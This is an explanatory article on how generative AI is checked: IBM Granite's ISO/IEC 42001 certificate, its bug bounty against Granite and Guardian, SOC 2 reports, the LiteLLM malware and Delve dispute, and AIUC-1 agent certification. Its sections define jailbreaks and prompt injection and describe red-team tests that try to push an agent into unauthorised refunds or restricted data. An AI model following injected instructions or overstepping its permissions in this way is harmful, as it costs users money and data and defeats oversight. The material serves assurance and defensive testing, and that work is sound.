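# Audits, certifications and bug bounties as security checks on generative AI models

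## What the three kinds of check are

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. The companies that build them do most of the testing, but outsiders also check the models in three main ways. A certification body can examine a company or product against a published standard and issue a certificate. In an audit, independent assessors, who may be academics, government institutes or audit firms, test a model or examine how its developer works. A developer can also run a bug bounty, inviting many researchers to look for flaws, usually for money.

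Granite, IBM's family of freely downloadable language models, has both a certificate and a bug bounty. Shortly before releasing Granite 4.0 in October 2025, IBM obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work, after an audit by the firm Schellman. According to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, the process took under three months and ended with zero non-conformities, meaning that Schellman recorded no unmet requirements. The bounty runs through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers. It offers invited researchers up to $100,000 in total for making Granite misbehave while a second model, Granite Guardian, screens its inputs and outputs, according to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*.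 IBM also signs the model files cryptographically, which lets anyone confirm where they came from, though signing isn't itself an outside check.

A bank considering Granite could use the certificate to learn something about how IBM runs its AI work, a bounty result to learn whether a few researchers got past one particular arrangement of models, and the signature to confirm that the files are IBM's. It still couldn't be sure how Granite would behave inside its own software.

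### Weights, safeguards and ways around them

A language model works by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts well. The largest Granite 4.2 model has 30 billion weights. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at them. Google (2025), explaining its support for signed models, described a model as an uninspectable collection of weights and warned that an attacker who tampers with them can do real harm to the people who run it. Testing is also difficult because a model can answer the same question differently the second time, so one good answer proves little.

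Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or being misused. Training can teach a model to refuse certain requests. A filter, such as Guardian, sits outside the model and blocks bad requests or answers.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests and is therefore far more useful to an attacker.

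In a prompt injection attack, the user may be entirely innocent. The attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as though the user had given it. This matters most for models that act as well as answer, such as Granite 4.2, which IBM built to call tools, search and run code in a terminal.

Granite is also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. IBM calls it open-source, a term that in its fuller sense also requires the developer to release the code and training data. Anyone who downloads Granite can leave Guardian off or retrain the model, and is then running a system that no checker has examined.

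### Who does the checking

Developers know far more about their models than buyers do and have reasons to report good news. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers cannot see quality and so will not pay for it; an audit or certificate helps because it is hard to fake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may not fully understand the risks of their own systems, and that release deadlines pressure safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early.

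Self-assessment is still the norm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on checking AI, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow an independent third party (some allow either). Independent checks tend to come at certification, after development is finished.

The usual vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards but does not certify anyone. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), sorts checks by the interest of whoever performs them. When IBM tests Granite, the check is first-party. When the bank tests Granite before adopting it, the check is second-party, because the bank has a user's interest in the result. A third-party check is performed by someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the result.

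Whether a check is first-party or third-party depends more on who controls it than on who hired the checker. A consultant who runs an internal audit under IBM's direction is still doing first-party work, whereas Schellman can be a third party even with IBM as its client. The bounty fits this scheme rather badly because the attackers are outsiders who choose their own attacks, but IBM sets the scope and its staff read the reports.

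Four more words need separating, because companies use them loosely.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. IBM Research reports a first-party evaluation in which attacks from HarmBench, a public test of resistance to harmful requests, succeeded only 0.03% of the time against Granite paired with Guardian. GuardBench, which measures how well guardrail models like Guardian detect harmful content, was developed outside IBM. IBM Research's article *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* credits it to researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who assembled 40 datasets for it, five of them new. Both tests produce scores, but somebody else has to decide whether a score is good enough.

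An auditor starts with a claim or a list of criteria and gathers evidence to find out whether the claim is true or the criteria are met. Under ISO's definition, the requirements must be fixed before the audit starts. An auditor may well use evaluations as evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want audits of the leading developers to include them. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels for stating how much confidence an audit supports.

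Certification is a formal statement, which can follow an audit, that something meets a standard within a set scope and for a set period. Accreditation is one level up and applies to the certifier. ANAB, an American accreditation body, recognised Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001 work in 2024, which is the reason to think Schellman is competent to judge IBM. Soule and Bergmann wrote in *IBM Granite 4.0* that Granite had received "accreditation" under the standard, but that term describes the certifier's credential.

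### From a claim to a decision

Every check follows much the same steps. Somebody makes a claim, and a scope defines which systems, versions, sites and risks it covers. The checker gathers evidence and judges whether it supports the claim, and somebody publishes a statement. Then a person who took no part in the check uses the statement to make a decision, for example whether to buy a model or insure a company that uses one.

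Filled in for Granite, the steps look like this.

| | Certificate | Bounty | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | IBM manages its Granite work as ISO/IEC 42001 requires | Granite with Guardian on resists attack | The files come from IBM, unaltered |
| Scope | The AI management system for Granite language models | Model and guardrail in a business-like setting | One set of model files |
| Evidence | Schellman's examination of policies, data practices and technical safeguards | Attacks that invited researchers report | A calculation on the downloaded files |
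| Judgement | Schellman's | IBM's | The user's own software |
| Statement | A certificate | No commitment to publish results | Pass or fail |
| Decision it can inform | Whether to rely on IBM's way of working | Whether Granite plus Guardian is robust enough to use | Whether to load the files |

The certificate covers an organisation, the bounty covers a configured system under attack, and the signature shows where a file came from. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. IBM could run an exemplary management system and still release a correctly signed model that a determined outsider could break in an afternoon.

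The certificate is better evidence of good practice the harder it would have been for a careless company to get one. This follows from the used-car argument, because buyers learn nothing from a signal that is easy to get. One would expect zero non-conformities in under three months from a well-run organisation facing a demanding audit, but also from an average one facing an easy audit. Gauthier and Leist favour the first explanation. Their announcement names the subjects the audit covered but not what Schellman tested under each, so an outsider can't really tell which explanation is right.

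The bounty covers Granite running with its guardrail, Guardian. IBM Research wanted attacks on Granite as businesses are supposed to deploy it, and saw little use in jailbreaks that Guardian would have stopped anyway. HackerOne describes the same set-up and counts flaws in the guardrail as well as in the model. This is the right test for a bank that runs Guardian, but a bank that leaves it off would learn very little from a clean result. Even with Guardian on, a bounty that turns up few flaws is hard to interpret, because the system may be strong, or too few researchers may have been invited, or the rewards may have been too small to hold their attention. The 0.03% figure doesn't resolve this, because it comes from a fixed test of attacks that somebody had already collected, and bounty hunters are paid to find new ones.

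The signature supports the firmest but narrowest conclusion of the three, that an IBM identity signed exactly these files. To check this, the user downloads the model with a small signature file and runs a verification program. IBM warns users to make sure first that nobody has added, removed or changed anything, so a bank that retrains Granite can no longer verify the result against IBM's signature. IBM still describes model signing as experimental.

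### How a scope gets lost

Most of the misunderstanding happens between the statement and the decision. Schellman certified a management system, but Soule and Bergmann introduced the Granite 4.0 models as the first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification. Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, reported this in TechRepublic as IBM's claim about the models. Kate Soule, who leads product management for IBM's models, told IBM's in-house publication that she hoped customers would trust an "ISO-certified open-source model" to reflect "the same guarantees IBM puts into its products". But ISO's vocabulary standard states that a certificate does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. IBM does offer a guarantee for Granite, an indemnity against some copyright and similar claims when customers use the models on IBM's own platform, but it is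 unrelated to the audit. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* more carefully attributes the certificate to the management system.

Auditors call this problem the "expectations gap", which Brundage and colleagues define as the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job the auditor took on.

A published scope is the main protection against it. ServiceNow, a business software company certified under the same standard, states the scope of its certificate in a footnote. The certificate covers the management system behind its AI products, in the company's roles as producer and provider of AI, and is tied to a numbered and dated document listing the controls that apply. The Granite name can mislead readers about what is certified. IBM's certificate is for language models, but its *Granite 4.2 Language Models* page on the model-sharing site Hugging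 Face lists separate Granite collections for speech, vision, time series and maps, and another for Guardian. The newest Granite speech models contain no language model, so on IBM's wording they fall outside the certificate. It is less clear whether Guardian does, which is a problem because much of the bounty depends on it.

A check's scope also becomes outdated over time. IBM released Granite 4.2 in August 2026, as iMagazine reported in *IBM wypuszcza modele Granite 4.2* (2026), about ten months after Granite 4.0. The certificate can carry over to the new models while it's valid, because it covers a way of working rather than a version. The bounty's findings carry over much less well. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on top of the 4.0 models, so nobody can assume that the new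 models fail in the same places. The signature doesn't carry over at all, so a buyer has to verify the new files from scratch.

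## Certifying how a company manages AI

Schellman certified an AI management system at IBM. ISO publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They define an AI management system as the parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for its AI work, together with the processes for meeting those objectives (ISO/IEC, 2025). The company picks the objectives, and the auditors check whether it has a working system for meeting them.

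Any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI can apply, so a company that trains language models and an insurer that only uses one can hold the same certificate.

### From scope to certificate

A company first chooses the scope, which could be all of its AI work or, as with IBM, one family of models. Within that scope, it assesses its risks and the effects its AI systems could have on people. It then goes through the controls listed in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 and records which apply. A control is a specific measure against a risk, such as a rule about who may approve a release. Auditors call this record a statement of applicability, and it is the numbered, dated document that ServiceNow cites in its footnote. Without it, a reader can't tell which controls a certified company had to have.

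Some companies pay for a preliminary assessment before the formal audit. *AI management system certification* (2025), a brochure from the British Standards Institution, describes an optional assessment that looks for gaps and reduces the risk of having to repeat an audit stage. A company that has done this should show fewer problems in the formal audit. A clean result, like the zero non-conformities IBM announced, can therefore mean that a company found and fixed its gaps early, which is good, but it can't show how large the gaps were.

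The formal audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents to check whether its management system is complete. In stage 2, they sample records and interview staff to find out whether people follow it. The auditors grade any non-conformities by severity, and the company has to fix them.

The auditors may not see everything. Before the audit, the certifier has to ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material. ISO/IEC's examples are source code, raw data and records of how well the controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. The rule is sensible but leaves a lot to the certifier's judgement, and a buyer shouldn't assume that the auditors of an AI developer looked at its code or training data.

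The certificate runs for three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a recertification audit at the end. In between, the certifier can carry out special audits, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope.

### The rules for certifiers

Certifiers have standards of their own. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for certifying any management system, whether for quality, information security or AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds the rules for AI. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, COFRAC in France and ANAB in the United States, can use both when they accredit certifiers. ANAB, however, accredited Schellman before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

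The newer standard sets specific requirements for auditors. Each needs an education equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in auditing. They must also have done ten days of auditing or three complete audits in the past five years, but these can be audits of quality or information security systems. Team leaders should have learned under someone who has conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed in 2025, so ISO/IEC accepts experience of information security audits instead until the end of 2027.

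One year of AI work isn't much preparation for judging a leading developer's safety testing. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the team as a whole to cover every technical area in the scope, such as natural language processing. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. This brings auditors closer to what a model does, but only after the harm has happened.

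Other rules protect impartiality. A certifier can't consult for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It can't run their internal audits either, even under another name. It may point out where a client could improve but not recommend a particular solution. It may also assess a client before the audit, but only to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready.

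BSI's rehearsal comes close to that line. BSI says the step determines "scope, readiness, and capability", which nearly matches the exemption, but also calls it "advisory" and promises to identify areas where the client should take further action. A certifier can probably stay within the rule by identifying what is missing and letting the client work out how to fix it, though in practice this gives the client most of the advice it needs.

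The ban on consulting also applies only to the certifier. A different company can write the client's policies, collect its evidence and prepare it for the audit. Many companies offer these services, and the LiteLLM case below involves one of them.

### Why a certificate sets no minimum for safety

A valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that, within the stated scope, a company had a management system that met the standard and that its staff seemed to be following it when the auditors looked. The standard doesn't set a minimum score for models on any safety test.

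Suppose a company has a rule that no model is released until a named manager has approved the test results. An auditor would pick several releases and check their approvals. If each approval was signed before launch, the company has followed its rule in those cases. But the manager may have approved a model that gave dangerous answers to one request in twenty, because the company accepts up to one in ten. A stricter company might have refused to release the same model, and both companies could be certified.

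Under ISO/IEC's rules, the certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. IBM presented Granite 4.0 as the first open models to receive the certification, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. A company that wants a mark on its product needs certification under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, or a scheme such as AIUC-1, which involves attacking the product. Certifiers must also carry insurance in proportion to their clients' revenue, but it covers failures in the clients' organisational duties, not in their products.

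The certifier BSI sells algorithm auditing and dataset testing as separate services, which suggests that its certificate doesn't include them. BSI still tells customers in its brochure that certification "demonstrates ethical AI practices", which an audit of procedures can't establish.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers data quality, cyber security and the checking of algorithms, among other things. A company that assesses risks before a release and makes someone responsible for them is more likely to notice a dangerous model than a company that does neither. Certification is therefore a reason to expect somewhat better models from a company on average, other things being equal, but not a reason to think that any particular model is safe.

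### How a SOC 2 report differs

American business customers more often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, which gives the opinion of an independent accountant who has examined the company, so it isn't strictly a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) oversees these reports, which aren't specific to AI. As TechInformed explains, they cover controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

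A report has four main parts and sometimes a fifth. It opens with the auditor's opinion. The company then states that its account is accurate and, in the third part, describes its systems. The fourth part lists the controls, with the auditor's tests and conclusions for each, and the company can add further information in a fifth. The company may supply the description and the list of controls, but the tests and conclusions must be the auditor's own. In a Type II report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over an observation period, often several months.

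A SOC 2 report gives a careful reader more information than an ISO certificate, which shows the outcome and scope but not the individual tests. But Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), describes a Type II report as an attestation that specific controls worked during a limited period, and says it "was never meant to be a security guarantee".

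### The LiteLLM malware

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. In March 2026 the company behind it advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and certification under ISO 27001, the information security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001.

On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index that programmers install Python software from. The malware was designed to steal passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from any machine that installed it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) report in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Krrish Dholakia and Ishaan Jaff run LiteLLM, so this is the company's own account.

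Many users could have downloaded the malware in forty minutes. TechInformed found that PyPI recorded about 3.5 million LiteLLM downloads on one day a week later, or nearly 100,000 every 40 minutes. That figure includes older, clean versions, so the number of victims was presumably lower. The company says users of LiteLLM's official cloud service and Docker image were not affected. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed his machine, and it might have stayed up longer without that bug.

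The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. They had compromised Trivy five days earlier, and LiteLLM ran it automatically while building each release. Dholakia and Jaff blame three weaknesses in their own set-up. Every step of the build shared one environment, long-lived publishing credentials were stored where any step could read them, and LiteLLM hadn't restricted Trivy to a specific version.

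A good audit might have helped prevent this. A competent auditor could question long-lived credentials in a shared environment, and SOC 2 includes a criterion on how a company manages its suppliers. But the auditor tests the controls on the company's list, which may not cover how releases are built in this much detail. The observation period for a Type II report would also have ended before anyone tampered with Trivy. An auditor might even have counted the scanner in LiteLLM's favour, since running one on every release looks like good practice.

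An honest report could therefore have existed alongside the malware, and users could not have relied on it to check on 25 March whether their copy was safe. Within days, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gave checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, for the versions the company had verified as clean. Users could calculate the code for their own copy and compare the two. By 30 March, the company had also released a new version from a rebuilt system that kept the build steps separate.

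### The accusations against Delve

TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing audits, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. A few days before the malware attack, a former customer, writing anonymously, had accused Delve of faking its clients' compliance.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) is based on a spreadsheet that the company Delve had accidentally left public, with links to hundreds of clients' audit reports. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the collection, 493 contained the same sentence about security software in the section where each company is supposed to describe its own systems. All 259 Type II reports had identical tests and conclusions. Some reports contained the auditor's verdict before the client had filled in a description of its business.

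For three of the controls, the middle column of the table gives the obvious evidence an auditor should ask for. The last column paraphrases what the leaked reports had instead, a conclusion that DeepDelver found in every Type II report.

| Control | Evidence an auditor would want | Conclusion in all 259 reports |
|---|---|---|
| The company documents security incidents and their causes | The response policy, and the write-up of a real incident | Could not test, because nobody reported an incident |
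| The company deletes customers' data when they leave | Deletion records for a customer who left | Could not test, because no customer left |
| The company has cyber insurance | A current insurance policy | Could not test, because nobody reported a cyber incident |

The first conclusion is plausible for any one small company over three months. The second becomes very hard to believe for 259 companies at once. The third doesn't make sense even for one company, since an auditor can read an insurance policy whether or not there has been an incident.

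Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, carry out the audits and issue the reports, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It attributes the similar wording to standard templates that its competitors also use. DeepDelver had also objected to ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve describes these minutes as starting points for customers to edit. In a video on 3 April, Delve's founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

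Nobody seems to dispute that the documents came from Delve. In an email to clients that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports. The dispute is about what the drafts mean. Templates can easily explain why hundreds of companies describe their security in the same words, but they explain the test results much less well. By Delve's own account, the client gets a draft to edit before the auditors test the controls, so a draft shouldn't contain any results.

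These may have been placeholders that the auditors replaced after doing real tests. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors simply signed. Comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' working papers would settle the question. DeepDelver is also an anonymous and angry former customer who admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be untrue. None of this establishes whether LiteLLM's report was sound.

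Delve's business still suffered quickly. On 24 March, the day of the malware, it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certifications through Vanta, a rival of Delve, and find independent auditors. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x as other clients that were moving away from Delve. By 9 April, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). One of Delve's founders called this "parting ways".

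### What a buyer can notice

A buyer normally sees one report from one supplier. The most damaging evidence against Delve came from comparing hundreds of reports, which was possible only because of the leak. Even side by side, two reports didn't look alike at first, because company names and logos of different sizes pushed the text onto different pages. DeepDelver had to search the text by computer to find the repetition.

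A buyer could have caught the insurance entry in a single report, but only by reading it closely, and many apparently don't. DeepDelver recalls that quite a few large customers never opened the report from DeepDelver's company and just ticked a box. Others asked for the risk assessment and the penetration test results. The company had never had a penetration test, so it couldn't answer honestly and lost several deals. Questions can therefore expose an unsound report, but the buyer has to ask for the evidence behind it.

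IANS, which advises companies on security, recommends checking whether the auditor is accredited, whether it designed its own tests, and whether it has a business relationship with the software vendor that prepared the client for the audit. A company can also pick five to ten of its own controls at random and check that each has up-to-date evidence. These precautions are reasonable, but they take work that certificates are largely meant to spare buyers.

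By the used-car argument, a badge should be harder for a careless company to get, but DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve is a worrying example of the opposite. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included, once the client mentioned a competitor. Much of the client's work was then accepting documents that Delve had already filled in. The client could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any of this work, and more than half of the listed measures were never put in place. If the account is accurate, a careless company could get the badge with less work than a careful one, which would have spent a week correcting the documents.

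ISO/IEC 42001 has some protection against this, because its certifiers can't outsource the work and the person who reviews an audit report has to meet nearly the same requirements as the auditors. But Delve's customers obtained ISO 27001 certificates as well as SOC 2 reports, and 81 of the leaked files were ISO 27001 forms, so the ISO name alone doesn't guarantee a sound audit. Before relying on an AI management certificate, a buyer should at least ask for the scope, the statement of applicability and the name of the body that accredited the certifier.

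## Certifying an AI product by attacking it

Schellman could certify IBM's management system without trying to break Granite. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents launched in July 2025, requires attacks on the product itself, before certification and at least every three months afterwards. AI agents are products in which a model takes actions, such as changing customer records or paying refunds. The standard belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up whose other business is insurance for AI agents.

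AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Before the July 2026 release, it had 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a consulting service. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so these counts can change. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from a company that sells security testing for AI, describes a January 2026 revision that changed dozens of requirements and added a large set of controls for voice agents.

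A buyer needs to know which optional controls a company chose. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response lists human intervention as an optional control, so two agents can hold the same certificate even if only one of the companies behind them had to show that its staff can step in.

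### From scope to retest

Suppose a software company sells an agent that handles refunds for online shops. It first agrees on the scope of the audit with an auditor. Sensiba, an American accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, starts by defining the agent, reviewing how it is built, deciding what evidence to collect and noting initial gaps. The company can then close those gaps before the audit. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has less work to do because some of the controls overlap.

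Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the company decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. It could submit an agent that answers questions about delivery times and leave out the one that pays refunds.

The auditor then reviews the controls. In its filing, AIUC gives the example of an agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund, for which the evidence would include settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on its transactions and records of the tools it has used. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February 2026, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same kind of review. AIUC itself accredits these auditors, whereas a national body such as ANAB accredits ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

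AIUC runs the attacks. Mindgard says the auditors do, but AIUC is better placed to know. Testers would try to trigger unauthorised actions by the refund agent, reach restricted data and draw the agent into decisions outside its job. Other tests check for harmful answers and invented facts. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms and holds the certificate, describes thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. The attacks don't test every control, however. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls.

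AIUC reviews the results and the auditor's material, then issues a certificate valid for 12 months. It repeats the technical tests at least quarterly. Mindgard found no published procedure for failed retests, so a buyer can't assume that an agent with a valid certificate passed its latest retest. Zeltser sensibly advises buyers to ask for that result.

It also isn't clear how well an agent has to do to pass. AIUC recommends that an assessment record its acceptance criteria, but companies tend to announce the number of tests without giving a pass mark. CFO Dive reports that more than 900 tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities in an agent built by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. There may have been minor ones, and a reader can't tell where AIUC draws the line between minor and major.

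### Who has the certificate

ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, was the first company to get an AIUC-1 certificate. KPMG's certificate covers an internal agent that interviews the firm's staff to collect their expertise. Cursor and Lovable, which both make AI coding tools, are also certified. BlackLine, a maker of financial software, was certified in November 2026, as Bramwell reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

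On 30 June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, added AIUC-1 to its public registry, where buyers can look for certified providers. The listing isn't much of an independent endorsement, since the Alliance helped develop the standard, according to KPMG.

BSI tells customers that the certificate helps them show their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC was more careful when it told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate doesn't show whether a bank has set up a particular agent properly.

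### What a clean result proves

Even if the refund agent passes 5,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could be above zero, because a rare failure might not have occurred in those tests.

Let p be the chance that the agent fails any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

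(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). The equation then gives np ≈ 3, because ln 20 is 2.996, so p is about 3/n. For 5,000 tests, the limit is 0.06%. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 5,000 clean tests can't rule out a rate below the limit with this much confidence.

A rate of 0.06% would mean about 600 failures in a million uses as hostile as the tests. Most shoppers never attack a refund agent, so the failure rate for them is probably lower. But an attacker can keep trying. At 0.06%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^1000, or about 45%.

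| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million similar uses at that limit | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.33% | 3,300 | 96% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 | 45% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 1% |

The first three rows roughly match reported test counts. KPMG's agent underwent more than 900 tests. The automation company UiPath announced more than 2,000 scenarios, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, and Mindgard puts the whole library at over 5,000. The last row shows the number of clean tests needed to bring a persistent attacker's chance of success down to 1%, about sixty times the number of scenarios in that library.

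The table assumes no failures of any kind, a stronger result than KPMG reported. For KPMG's agent, the 0.33% limit could apply only to critical and major failures. The limit is higher if AIUC tolerates some failures. With five failures in 5,000 tests, it would be about 0.21%.

The total also doesn't show how many tests addressed each risk. KPMG's 900 covered invented facts, unsafe content and prompt injection, among other things. If 180 of them were prompt injections (a made-up figure), a clean result would put the upper limit on the failure rate for that kind of attack at about 1.7%. A shop worried about thieves tricking its refund agent should ask how many tests covered that risk and what happened in them.

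### Why the risk may be higher still

The failure rate in these calculations is an average over the testers' scenarios, but attackers can try other requests. They can also read the agent's replies and adjust whatever nearly worked. An agent could pass all 5,000 tests and still fail every time on one request that the testers didn't include. Scenarios based on past incidents are a sensible place to start, but they are probably least useful for predicting how an agent will handle new attacks.

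The tests aren't independent either. Mindgard explains that the 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same attack, such as translations into several languages. In an extreme case, the library might hold 100 tricks in 50 versions each, with all versions of a trick succeeding or failing together. A clean result would then count as only 100 tests, and the upper limit would be 3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried a new trick each time would have about even odds of succeeding within 23 attempts. The real library is presumably more varied, but its size doesn't show how much more.

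When an agent fails a test, the company can fix the weakness and have the testers try again. This makes the agent safer, and a certifier should encourage it. But a clean result on the second attempt is weaker evidence than 5,000 clean results on new tests, because the company may have fixed only the failures it was shown. Testers can avoid this problem by holding back some scenarios for the second round.

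AIUC lists product changes that should lead to a reassessment, including a new model version, different instructions, an added tool and a higher transaction limit. A software company might make several of these changes in a week, while the next scheduled retest could be three months away. Customers make changes too. If a shop raises the agent's refund limit from $50 to $5,000, the number of successful attacks may stay the same, but each one could cost a hundred times as much.

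Monitoring can lower the attacker's chance of success. At the same failure rate, blocking an account after ten suspicious requests would cut it from 45% to about 0.6%. The attacker might open more accounts, so the benefit depends on how hard that is.

### Whether insurance keeps the certifier honest

All of this assumes the testers are trying hard to find failures, and Zeltser explains why they might not be. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. An easier test would lead to more certified companies, and so more potential insurance customers.

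Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a company that disliked one agency's rating could try another, while only AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates. But the company still chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

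AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on the certified agents it insures. This is a good answer in principle, since most certifiers risk little more than their reputation if they miss a dangerous flaw. Insurance could also reward better testing, because an insurer that knows which agents are likely to fail can charge more to cover them.

The strength of the incentive depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. A partner issues the policy and would pay any claims, and Beazley is named as one such partner. AIUC designs the cover, sets the price and earns a commission, part of which may depend on keeping losses low.

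Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer pays a premium of $100,000, from which AIUC keeps $20,000 and can earn another $5,000 if losses stay low. A $2 million claim could then cost the partner $2 million and AIUC only $5,000. AIUC's real exposure would be larger, because a bad enough year could also wipe out its bonuses on other policies or drive the partner away. Even so, AIUC would run the test, and the partner would have the most to lose if it were lenient.

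Insurance is also a separate purchase. If a certified company never buys a policy, AIUC bears no insured loss when the company's agent fails. Even with a policy, not every harm would lead to a claim, since the people affected may never find out what happened or be unable to prove it.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance. It also warned that relying on too few assurance providers can become "a source of correlated false confidence". But in its disclosure, AIUC didn't mention its insurance business, the interest most relevant to this dispute.

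On the evidence so far, the objection is stronger than the reply, because the incentives to certify are plain, while the incentive to be strict depends on insurance terms known mostly through second-hand reports. Outsiders have little way of knowing whether AIUC's tests are lenient.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

AIUC could answer part of the objection by publishing its share of any losses, how many agents fail their first attempt, and how many lose their certificates after a retest. A certifier that sometimes turns away or suspends paying customers is more believable than one that never does, although a low failure rate could also mean that only well-prepared companies apply.

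Insurance claims would be better evidence, but comparing certified agents with uncertified ones could mislead. Certified agents might cause fewer losses because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. Comparing insured agents with each other would be more informative. If those with worse test results later led to more claims, after allowing for what each agent was permitted to do, the tests would be measuring real risk. This could take years. If each of 100 insured agents had a 2% yearly chance of a serious claim, an insurer would expect only two such claims a year, too few to show a pattern.

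An independent test would be much quicker. Researchers whom AIUC doesn't pay could attack a random sample of certified agents, using scenarios that neither AIUC nor the companies had seen. If they often found serious flaws in agents that had recently passed a retest, the founders' argument would look weak, whatever the terms of the insurance contracts.

The accountants' body AICPA may bring some outside scrutiny. In October 2026 it announced a joint certification with AIUC, which the two present as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The certification is still being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027. Buyers could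 work out the limits for themselves if the joint report described the attacks as fully as a SOC 2 report describes the auditor's tests, including the number of attempts and failures of each kind.

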